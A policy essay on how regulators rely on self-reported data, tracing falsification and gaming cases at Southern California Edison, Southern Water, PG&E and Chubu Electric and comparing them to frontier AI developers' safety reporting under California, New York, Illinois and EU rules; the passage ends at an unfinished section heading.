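# Self-reported compliance data and its reliability in regulating frontier AI developers

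## What regulated companies report, and what AI developers must report

Self-reported compliance data are information that a regulated company collects about its own conduct or results and reports to its regulator. For decades, electricity, gas and water companies have counted their own power cuts, leaks or sewage spills, and regulators have set prices and penalties partly on those counts. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring similar reporting from the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the European Union's rules for such models have begun to apply. AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, judge the results themselves, and publish or file their findings. Several utilities falsified their figures or found ways to make them look better, so the history of utility regulation can show what could go wrong with AI safety reports.

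### Why regulators rely on companies' own data

The most obvious reason regulators rely on companies' own data is cost. A large water company may run thousands of overflow pipes, any of which can spill at any hour. To count spills itself, a regulator would have to install and maintain a second set of sensors, and the public would pay twice for nearly the same numbers. Most of the evidence is also on company property, in control rooms, maintenance logs and billing systems, and the people who can tell a real spill from a faulty sensor mostly work for the company.

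The shortage of outside expertise is more acute in AI, because few people anywhere know how to train or test the largest models and the developers employ many of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of energy and consumer products to argue that regulation can build on industry's knowledge if there are robust ways to check safety claims independently. Most of the difficulty lies in providing those independent checks.

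### The reporting chain

A reported figure goes through five steps before a regulator sees it. For example, an electricity distributor, the company that runs the local wires, has to report how many minutes the average customer went without power in a year.

1. Choose what to measure. Somebody decides, for instance, that only cuts longer than three minutes count, and that cuts during exceptional storms do not.
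2. Measure. Equipment or control-room staff log when each cut began, when it ended and how many customers lost power.
3. Select and classify results. Staff decide which log entries are valid and which category each one belongs in, such as whether a cut on a windy night falls under the storm exemption.
4. Summarise. Analysts add up the minutes that all customers lost and divide by the number of customers.
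5. Submit. The company sends the figure to the regulator, typically once a year and with a senior manager's signature.

The regulator sees the output of step 5. A false log entry at step 2 and a generous reading of the storm rule at step 3 can produce the same number, so the regulator can't tell from the number which of them happened, or whether either did. Utility regulators usually do step 1 themselves, writing definitions, often long ones, so that every company counts the same thing in the same way. The company does the other steps.

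### How money comes to depend on the number

A company that owns the only wires or pipes in an area has no competitors, so a regulator limits what it may charge. On its own, such a limit can reward neglect. A distributor that lays off repair crews keeps the savings while its customers sit longer in the dark. To counter this, regulators tie part of the company's income to an outcome metric, a number that measures results and to which rewards, penalties or permissions are tied. In its simplest form the rule is

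$$R = B + k\,(T - M)$$

where $R$ is the revenue the company may collect, $B$ a base amount, $T$ the target, $M$ the figure the company reports, and $k$ the money attached to each unit of difference.

Suppose a distributor has one million customers, a target of 50 minutes and a rate of £1 million per minute. Its logs show 55 million customer-minutes lost over the year, 15 million of them on one stormy night. If that night counts, $M$ is 55 and the company loses £5 million. If its staff classify the night under the storm exemption, $M$ falls to 40 and the company gains £10 million. The classification is worth £15 million to the company, even though customers experienced the same outages. The exemption may well be justified, but the company earns $k$ for each minute taken off $M$, whether repair crews prevent the outage or analysts exclude it. Where managers' bonuses depend on the same metric,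 the people who supervise the count also have a personal stake in it.

Some metrics determine what a company is allowed to do rather than how much it is paid, and these are the closer parallel to AI. For example, a wastewater treatment plant may discharge into a river only while its samples stay within a limit, and a bad sample can mean expensive repairs or a halt.

### AI developers and the documents they write

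A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The three American state laws count a model as frontier if its training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. A developer might ask the model expert-written questions about handling viruses, or have it try to break into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. The results matter because the developer has a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which the framework requires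 stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon, and the developer might commit to better filters and tighter security before releasing a model that can do this. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card (or "model card") describing the model, the evaluations, their results and the safeguards.

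Developers produce these documents in the same five steps that the distributor uses to produce its figure. The developer picks the dangerous capabilities, the tests and the thresholds (step 1). Its staff choose the model version, tools and time limits, and run the tests (step 2). They decide which runs were valid and whether mixed results amount to crossing a threshold (step 3), condense all this into a system card (step 4) and publish it (step 5). The developer benefits from a low score on a weapons test, even though no regulator pays for one, because a result above the threshold commits it to extra safeguards or a delay while its rivals go on selling. That makes the score an outcome metric, though a looser one than minutes without power, because a threshold often depends on expert judgement rather than a single figure.

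### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A model must foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

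- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form do not count.

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

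Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, before or at its release. Developers below the revenue line need only give the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, a website, and a means of contact. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

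Some information goes only to the government. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule". These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the reports of critical safety incidents that developers must file with the same office. In published documents, developers may redact trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

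### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the Californian text on frameworks and transparency reports, but a few words are stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while a Californian developer must describe how it "approaches" them. Developers send their summaries on internal use to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one.

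New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The items that the act lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, none of which concerns safety. The act also lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. This power may matter more in the end than the disclosure statement. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power, so a regulator is more likely to start prescribing the contents of reports in New York than in California.

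Illinois's equivalent law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A disclosure statement much like New York's is due from 1 January 2027 and must be renewed yearly. From 1 January 2028, developers must also publish and follow a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the act's general effective date as 1 January 2027, so a large developer may owe Illinois summaries of assessments under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have one. The gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires the framework.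 Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims".

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country.

### The European Union

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, details one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is optional, and a provider may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate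 means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

A company that signs the EU code must keep a safety framework and reassess it at least every 12 months. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the company must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report covers how the company identified and analysed the systemic risks. The European regulator therefore gets an account of each model's risks directly, before release, while California's gets nothing comparable for released models beyond what the developer puts on its website.

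The EU's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The Commission's powers include demanding information and access to models.

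### Who writes the standard

When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory, but not standardized or objective. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

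The law leaves much of this chain to the developer. The legislature defined catastrophic risk, but the developer turns that definition into thresholds, picks the tests (step 1) and runs them (step 2). At step 3 it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether a worrying answer only repeats public information and so falls outside the definition. It also writes the criteria for when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so it helps decide when it has a duty to report. At step 4 the law requires only summaries, so the developer can keep the underlying results private. The law binds the developer closely only at step 5, where it requires publication at or before release, though the developer can propose its own timetable for the summaries on internal use.

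This differs substantially from utility regulation. The electricity distributor in the example can slant its classification of a storm, but it can't decide to count only power cuts longer than six hours, or report a different measure altogether. Common definitions also let a regulator compare a dozen distributors and ask why one reports much better results than its neighbours. AI developers' reports are much harder to compare because each company may use different tests and thresholds.

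The arrangement depends on large developers being bound by their own frameworks. In all three states, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives published promises some legal force, which voluntary ones lacked. It also gives developers a reason to be vague, because specific tests, numbers and deadlines are easier for the state's lawyers to enforce than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". New York's requirement of detail discourages vagueness, but how much will depend on how the new office and the courts interpret it. The European Code gives more detail on method, including how companies should build risk scenarios and criteria for acceptable risk, but the company still does the analysis and applies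 the criteria to its own model.

### The case for "trust but verify", and what is missing from it

The California Report of June 2025 was the first to set out "trust but verify" as an approach to governing frontier AI. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that would have created a state board to issue regulations and auditing standards. He then asked a group of academics and policy researchers for a better approach. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. They recommended policies that would generate evidence for later rules.

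*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the argument a year after SB 53 passed. It starts from the dilemma that governments may entrench bad rules if they fix them too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

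Letting developers handle step 1 does keep the tests closer to current models. An official AI test written into law in 2023 would be nearly worthless now because models have advanced so much, whereas a minute without electricity means the same thing it did thirty years ago. But the immaturity of the science also makes checking more important. If experts can't yet agree on what a sound evaluation looks like, an outsider who reads a summary has little chance of spotting an unsound one.

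SB 53 requires very little checking of what developers report. No public body has to examine whether a framework is adequate, whether the developer ran the tests it describes, or whether the published summary matches the results. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but not the internal-use summaries it also receives. The Attorney General can sue, and employees who work on these risks are protected if they report violations, but both measures help mainly once somebody suspects a problem. The statute seems to give government bodies little power to verify industry's claims, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as empowering them to do so. The same researchers conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

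The gap was partly a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another change on that list removed risk assessments for internally used models from public view. The enacted law therefore falls short of the California Report, which inspired it. The report called for disclosure under "clear standards developed by policymakers" and for robust independent verification, and SB 53 has neither in any developed form.

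Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California and the Carnegie reports, so the second does not independently support the first. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. One of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they show that companies, regulators and would-be verifiers all recruit from the same small pool of experts.

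Illinois has gone furthest towards filling the gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, and the act's central requirement is that the developer follow a framework it wrote itself, so a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework.

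## How utilities falsified their performance data

Several utilities sent their regulators false figures for years, even with detailed definitions of what to count. Misreporting here means giving a regulator data that are false or that omit facts that would change their meaning. The two cases with the fullest public record are Southern California Edison and Southern Water. In both, the regulator drew on staff interviews, internal documents and the company's own investigation, so we can trace the false numbers to the people who produced them.

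### Edison's customer surveys

Southern California Edison supplies electricity to about 13 million people. In 1997 its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), began tying part of the company's income to results, a method called performance-based ratemaking. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) covers two of the outcome metrics, customer satisfaction and staff injuries. Edison submitted unreliable data on both for seven years, until the scheme ended in 2003.

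An independent firm, Maritz Research, measured customer satisfaction by phoning customers and asking them to rate Edison's service from 1 ("completely dissatisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied"), with an extra grade of 5+ for "delighted". The metric was the percentage of customers who gave a 5 or 5+, averaged over four parts of the company. Until 2001, each point above 67% earned Edison $2 million a year, up to $10 million. Scores from 61% to 67% earned nothing, and lower scores brought penalties on the same scale. Because of the averaging, a four-point rise in one part of the company could be worth $2 million a year.

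Most of the known manipulation happened in the planning department, whose staff design electrical connections and manage the work for the customer. Twice a month Edison sent Maritz a file of recent jobs, with a contact number for each. Maritz removed toll-free numbers and numbers that could not be real, then phoned a small share of the rest. Although Maritz conducted the interviews independently, it chose whom to call from a list that Edison's planners had filled in.

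A planner who expected a bad score had several ways of keeping the customer off the phone. According to Edison's own investigation, some planners:

- left the number blank, typed letters into it or scrambled the digits;
- swapped the last digits, and in some cases typed "98" or "99" in the extension field to mark the altered number;
- entered somebody else's number, such as their own, a relative's or one from a "5+ Customer List".

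Planners could also choose a friendlier contact on the same job. One planner testified that someone at a meeting asked whether the person laying the sprinklers could be the contact, and that management decided he could because he was involved in the project.

Meter readers could skew the survey results without supplying false numbers. They carried a handheld device and were supposed to press a button on it after any memorable conversation with a customer, good or bad. Maritz surveyed only customers for whom a reader had pressed the button, so a reader who had just argued with a customer could keep that customer out of the survey by not pressing it. Edison had no practical way to check. The company offered to return all the rewards it had earned from meter reading.

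Staff also tried to influence the customers who stayed on the list, which Edison called "selling the survey". They handed out pens, mugs and golf balls with 5+ slogans, and managers told them to mention the score at every customer contact. Some told customers that anything below a 5 counted as zero, and one planner said she had to answer the phone with "Five-plus is a must". None of this falsified an answer, and Edison defended much of it as explaining an odd scale. But Edison's own survey expert called it bad practice to tell customers that a low score would cost the employee money.

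### How much the false numbers changed the scores

Edison admitted that planners had falsified data but argued that this made no measurable difference. In 2002 it sent Maritz 83,791 orders, and Maritz completed 1,357 interviews from them. An Edison witness calculated that a planner would have to alter about 62 orders to affect a single survey, so any cheating was "greatly diluted".

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers would give a 5 or 5+, for a true score of 70%. If planners remove 50 dissatisfied customers from the list, 700 of the remaining 950 are satisfied, and the expected score rises to almost 74%. It rises by that much whether Maritz phones 20 people or 200, because a random sample reproduces whatever bias is in the list. Averaged with the other three departments, the gain would be nearly one point, or close to $2 million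 in a year when Edison was earning rewards.

It is less clear whether planners removed customers on anything like this scale. Edison hired a statistician, Richard Berk, who compared planners known to have altered numbers with the rest and found no material difference in their share of top scores. This is weak evidence, because Edison itself thought other planners had probably cheated without being identified, so the comparison group probably included cheaters. Berk's better argument was that if cheating had inflated the scores, they should have dropped when it stopped in 2004, but they did not.

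The CPUC rejected Berk's analysis and relied on staffing evidence instead. An early-retirement offer in 1996 had cut the number of planners from about 250 to 116 in 1997, and their replacements were inexperienced and had more work. Yet the department's scores from 1998 to 2000 were well above those of 1994 and 1995, when it was fully staffed with experienced people. The commission concluded that falsification and pressure on customers had caused the increase.

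That inference is plausible but uncertain, since customers may have liked the new recruits, whom Edison chose partly for their communication skills. On the other hand, Edison had 296 planners by 2004, and better service may have hidden the effect of ending the fraud. The size of the distortion is therefore unknown. The commission wrote that Edison's conduct had made it impossible to reconstruct the true results, and it took back all the customer satisfaction rewards because it could no longer rely on the data. Those rewards, the injury rewards, some employee bonus money and a fine came to $146 million, according to a CPUC press release (2008).

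### Who knew at Edison

In hearings in late 2006, Edison blamed only lower-level managers and employees for the misconduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*. It had fired 11 people and disciplined 46, none of them senior managers. In its testimony, Edison wrote of "certain employees" in some of its district offices. But in its 2004 internal report, the company had counted at least 36 people in the department who took part in deliberate misconduct, and said there were probably more.

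The commission's investigators questioned at least 40 employees under oath or in interviews and read the statements of hundreds more. Several employees described meetings where the project manager responsible for survey scores hinted at what he wanted. A supervisor remembered him saying of unhappy customers, "If that customer doesn't like us, he won't be getting a phone call." A planner recalled that the manager told staff to do whatever it took and said he would deny having told them so.

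A vice president told Edison's lawyers he was sure that every planner had at some time "slipped a digit" to avoid a bad survey. He thought this was natural because staff were evaluated on the results. He said he had told the project manager to stop it, but he hadn't asked who was involved, and he never reported the problem to his own superior. One planner recalled the vice president telling staff to do what they had to do and not to tell him about it.

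Edison answered that these accusations were vague and uncorroborated, that they came from a handful of the hundreds of people interviewed, and that both men denied knowing that planners picked the contacts likely to score highest. The CPUC believed the employees, partly because they had testified against their own employer and often against themselves. It found the evidence "overwhelming that management knew". The judge who first heard the case had written that *senior* management knew, a conclusion that Edison's chief executive rejected (Los Angeles Times, *Edison argues for lower fine*). The commission worded its final finding more carefully, saying that some managers encouraged the falsification and that others were in a position to know about it but failed to investigate thoroughly.

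The department was under pressure to meet a benchmark that dated from its years of full staffing and was now hard to reach. The vice president said that he and his colleagues "could not just leave" satisfaction at 65% while they rebuilt the workforce. A planner with poor scores risked losing a bonus or a promotion. In 2002 the commission raised the benchmark from 64% to 69%, the average of the latest nine years of results. Some of those results had been manipulated, so the cheating probably helped raise the target that honest planners had to meet.

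Edison's internal checks did little to stop this. In mid-2002 planning managers learned that Maritz was rejecting more than a third of the department's numbers as invalid. Edison later blamed this mainly on mismatched computer systems, which may be largely true, but such a high rejection rate also made false numbers harder to notice. When an anonymous letter alleged manipulation in March 2003, the company's auditors concluded that any problems were inadvertent. Edison brought in outside lawyers only after a second letter in November.

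### Edison's injury records

The injury metric was the rate of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. It counted both cases serious enough for the official safety log and minor ones that needed only first aid. Edison earned a reward if the rate was below the benchmark, initially 13.0, and collected $20 million for 1997 to 2000.

Anyone familiar with injury data should have doubted Edison's figures at a glance. The company reported more serious injuries than minor ones in every year from 1997 to 2002, although minor injuries are normally far more common.

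| Year | First-aid cases reported | Cases on the official safety log |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 |

Investigators later found 185 first-aid cases from 2002 at a single site, Mohave, that were missing from the company's count. That was more than twice the 72 it had reported for its entire workforce.

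Some of this was neglect. Edison never set up a system to collect all first-aid cases, and the manager who designed the metric admitted he had no clear definition of first aid. The historical data used to set the benchmark was incomplete in the same way, so undercounting did not by itself guarantee a reward. Edison argued that nobody could make 12,000 employees report every minor first-aid case, which is a fair objection to the metric but a poor excuse for claiming money based on it year after year.

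Edison's failure to record serious injuries is harder to excuse. An internal audit in 1999 found that staff had left more than 100 cases off the 1998 log. Correcting the log turned a reported fall of 8% into a rise of at least 4%. At the San Onofre nuclear plant, the site's safety group classified injuries as not recordable, and most of the disputed decisions clearly broke state rules. Edison's auditors, lawyers and workers' compensation staff all knew of the dispute, but the misclassification continued for five years.

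Much of the suppression started with the injured workers. Some treated their own injuries or saw a personal doctor instead of the company's, and some booked the lost time as sick leave or holiday. Edison concluded that its bonuses had contributed significantly to this, especially those that depended on a whole group's record or grew with each month free of injuries. A worker who reported a sprain could cost colleagues money. Supervisors also had reason to discourage reports, because a high count could bring them discipline or a lower bonus.

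Edison's survey went wrong at step 2 of the reporting chain, measurement, because planners interfered with the call list before the calls began. The injury count started from a poor definition at step 1, then went wrong again at step 2, when workers stayed silent, and at step 3, when the safety group put cases in the wrong category. The two investigations didn't cover Edison's data on power cuts, which the commission left to a second phase that ended in a settlement (CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement*).

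### Southern Water's missing samples

Southern Water runs 365 sewage treatment works in the south of England. About 300 of them have permits with numerical limits on the quality of the water they release. Until the end of 2008, the Environment Agency, the environmental regulator, took the samples that show whether a works meets those limits. From 2009, the water companies took the samples themselves. Ofwat, which regulates the prices and service of water companies in England and Wales, described what followed in a penalty notice in June 2019 (Ofwat, 2019). Its final decision in October left the penalty unchanged.

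The scheme depended on a rule about missing samples. Sometimes no water is leaving a small treatment works when the sampler arrives, for example late at night or during maintenance. Under the self-monitoring programme, the Environment Agency treated such a "no-flow event" as a pass, and the company didn't have to return for another sample. A works likely to fail a test could therefore pass by releasing nothing that day.

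Staff needed to know when the sampler was coming, and they could easily find out. Official guidance required companies to keep the schedule from the people who operated the works. But Southern Water coordinated these visits with separate sampling under European rules, and the European samples were taken first, which gave operators about 24 hours' notice. Employees also circulated lists of expected dates. One explained in a 2015 email, "Osm always taken after urban", where "urban" was the European programme.

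Operators then stopped the flow by driving sewage away in tankers, pumping treated water round the works again, diverting incoming sewage to storm tanks or switching off the pumping stations that fed the site. According to a February 2013 report on the works at Warnham, tankers were there to ensure that nothing left the site, and would return the next morning "or until a sample is taken". Eight days later, the company recorded a no-flow event there. It gave the Environment Agency false reasons for such events.

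The company later reviewed 584 no-flow events from between 2010 and 2017 and judged 99 very probably artificial and another 71 probably artificial, together 29% of the total. Outside consultants checked the method, but the judgements were the company's own. The true number could well be higher, because the company put an event in the lowest category when it found little or no documentary evidence that it was artificial, and operators who arranged these events in person would have left no such evidence.

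### What a few false passes were worth

Two metrics depended on the samples: the share of treatment works that complied with their permits, and the share of the population served by works that did not. Ofwat used both to set penalties that would lower customers' bills. The table compares the number of failing works that Southern Water originally reported with the number after it counted both groups of suspect events as failures.

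| Year | Failing works, as reported | Failing works, as restated |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 10 of 277 | 10 of 277 |
| 2012–13 | 7 of 277 | 7 of 277 |
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 12 of 298 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 6 of 295 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 of 293 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 3 of 293 |
| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 4 of 309 |

Small changes in reported compliance made a large difference to the penalties. From 2015 the target was 100% compliance, with no penalty down to 97.7% and the maximum of £16.8 million a year at 96.8%. With 293 works, Southern Water would pay nothing for six failures and the maximum for ten. Penalties rose even more steeply on the population metric, the share of people who depended on a failing works. The company reported 0% in 2015–16, but the restated figure was 2.6%, enough on its own for a penalty of £16.8 million. Ofwat calculated that Southern Water avoided about £75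 million in penalties over the whole period.

In its annual report for 2015–16, Southern Water described its 99.3% compliance as the best in its history. The corrected figure was 97.95%, which was still higher than in its worst years.

Even an honest count of failing works would have missed those that met their limits for treated water but released untreated sewage when their permits did not allow it. At Eastchurch, the treated water hadn't breached its limits in at least ten years. But the site couldn't handle the volume its permit required, and a board placed across the channel, perhaps for 25 to 30 years, sent much of the sewage to storm tanks too early, so the works released untreated sewage more often than it should have. When the company reviewed its works in 2017, it found that 165 of them had apparently released untreated sewage into the environment when their permits did not allow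 it. A later check of ten sites found that between 71% and 80% of the verified spills each year broke permit conditions, though it didn't establish how serious they were.

### Managers, directors and controls at Southern Water

Ofwat found that senior managers in the wastewater division had colluded to conceal how the works were performing, and that data manipulation was "the norm" there. Emails showed that some employees were plainly uncomfortable and that some felt pressured by senior managers to stop the flow. Ofwat concluded that the directors were "potentially unaware" of the manipulation, and criticised them for failing to create controls that would have exposed it.

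The board papers show how false information reached Southern Water's directors. They received a monthly performance dashboard, a report from the chief executive and regular environmental reports, nearly all describing improvement. In April 2016 the then chief executive told them that the company had achieved its best compliance in 15 years through "operational practice and targeted investment". Other papers credited a "culture of consequences" and a cultural shift. When Ofwat later asked which projects were behind these claims, a question the directors could usefully have asked at the time, Southern Water could find no documents for them.

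Southern Water's sampling manual largely followed the official guidance, including a requirement to photograph each no-flow event. But the wastewater division both ran the treatment works and monitored their compliance, so the managers who would have had to explain a failed sample also controlled the evidence of it. The company had few independent internal checks, and the external ones were poorly targeted. Even in December 2017, a month after the company discovered the practice and began investigating, a company scientist obtained sampling dates in advance, and operators received them with an instruction to "keep confidential" or "delete".

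Managers had something to hide because their equipment was in poor condition. Engineers who examined the files of ten works for Ofwat found undersized tanks, failed screens and slow repairs, even after repeated permit breaches. By January 2019 Southern Water's own inspections had found 991 problems at 245 works. Some were trivial, such as missing signs, but others involved monitors, flow controls and storage. The company estimated that the repairs needing capital investment would cost about £26 million, roughly a third of the penalties it had avoided.

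There is less evidence about the role of bonuses at Southern Water than at Edison. Southern Water acknowledged that its operational teams had put too much weight on the penalty targets, and that incentive schemes for senior managers might have encouraged them to avoid penalties improperly. It found little direct evidence that front-line staff were rewarded for stopping the flow. In its settlement with Ofwat, the company agreed not to pay bonuses for personal objectives on wastewater compliance when it misses its wastewater commitments.

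The practice ended only after the Environment Agency and then Ofwat had begun to investigate, and the company found the incriminating emails while collecting documents for Ofwat. The failure occurred at step 2, measurement, but the rule that counted a missing sample as a pass was part of step 1, which the regulator controlled. The parallel European programme required a new visit after a no-flow event. If the Environment Agency had required the same, stopping the flow would have delayed sampling by a few days at most.

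### PG&E's pipe markings and Chubu's earthquake data

The third case is also from California. Before digging, a contractor must notify the owners of buried pipes and cables, who normally have two working days to mark the lines' locations. Marking them late breaks the law, and a contractor who digs before they are marked may hit a gas main. In December 2018, the state's utility regulator opened an investigation into Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The regulator's safety staff alleged that between 2012 and 2017 the company had falsified tens of thousands of records to make late jobs appear on time.

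A job did not count as late if the contractor had agreed to a new start time, so an employee could hide a missed deadline by recording an agreement that was never made. The regulator's staff reported that PG&E had too few employees to mark its pipes, that managers pressed those employees to avoid late jobs, and that supervisors commonly knew about the false entries. The case ended in a settlement in 2020. The failure was at step 3, where a false note moved a job from one category to another.

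In the Japanese case, a utility submitted data to get permission to operate rather than to report its yearly performance. Chubu Electric wants to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka nuclear plant, which has been shut since 2011, and must first show that they could survive a severe earthquake. Engineers can't predict exactly how the ground will move, so they simulate the same earthquake many times with slightly different assumptions. Chubu had told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it ran 20 simulations and used the one closest to their average.

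In January 2026 the company disclosed that in some cases its staff had apparently instead produced many sets of 20 simulations and picked one set. In others, they had apparently first chosen the simulation they wanted, then selected the other 19 so that the chosen one was closest to the average. Either method could understate the shaking that the reactors must withstand. The authority suspended its safety review of the two reactors that month, and they can't restart without passing a review.

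Each simulation may have been sound, so the failure was in how they were selected, again at step 3. A reviewer given only the final 20 could have reproduced the answer. The same would be true if an AI developer ran a safety test in many ways and published one set of results. Of the four cases, Hamaoka is therefore the closest to the reports that AI laws now require.

### What the four cases share

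Employees at all four companies changed what went into the calculations, so a regulator who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Maritz added up real answers from real people, and Southern Water's laboratory had no reason to misreport the samples it received.

Most of the methods also relied on a reasonable exception. Survey firms have to discard wrong numbers, some treatment works do run dry, and contractors do agree to postpone. Each exception removed an unfavorable case from the count, or turned it into a success, without leaving an obvious gap. The number of exceptions would have been a useful warning, since a third of the planning department's phone numbers were invalid and Southern Water recorded 584 no-flow events in eight years. A reported success rate is of little use unless the regulator also learns how many cases the company left out, and why.

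The motives differed more. Bonuses clearly mattered at Edison, especially in injury reporting, but the evidence for them at Southern Water is limited, and at Hamaoka, Chubu stood to gain permission to restart. A shortage of staff or working equipment better explains three of the cases. Edison and PG&E had too few people for the work, and Southern Water had neglected its equipment, so local managers found it quicker and cheaper to falsify records than to meet the target. It is less clear that Chubu faced a standard it could not meet, rather than one that was expensive to meet.

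The companies also differed in how far up knowledge of the falsification reached. At Edison, some managers encouraged the fraud while others avoided learning the details. At Southern Water, senior managers in one division took part, but the directors may have known nothing. At PG&E, supervisors knew of false entries, according to the regulator's staff. Internal checks at Edison and Southern Water were weak for much the same reason. The people who could see the problem were responsible for the results or had no power to correct them. When Edison's auditors and lawyers questioned the San Onofre safety group's classifications, the group declined to change them.

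Misreporting can continue for years while a company files regular reports. It lasted about six years at PG&E, seven at Edison and eight at Southern Water. The four cases described here are ones that came to light, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misreporting is.

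## How companies improve a reported number without falsifying it

A company can improve its reported figures even when every measurement is genuine. It can leave out unfavourable samples, perform better while somebody is measuring, or bring a result just inside a limit. These are forms of gaming, which is improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Gaming is often hard to distinguish from misreporting, because leaving out a sample on technical grounds can change what the final number means.

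### Flint's two missing samples

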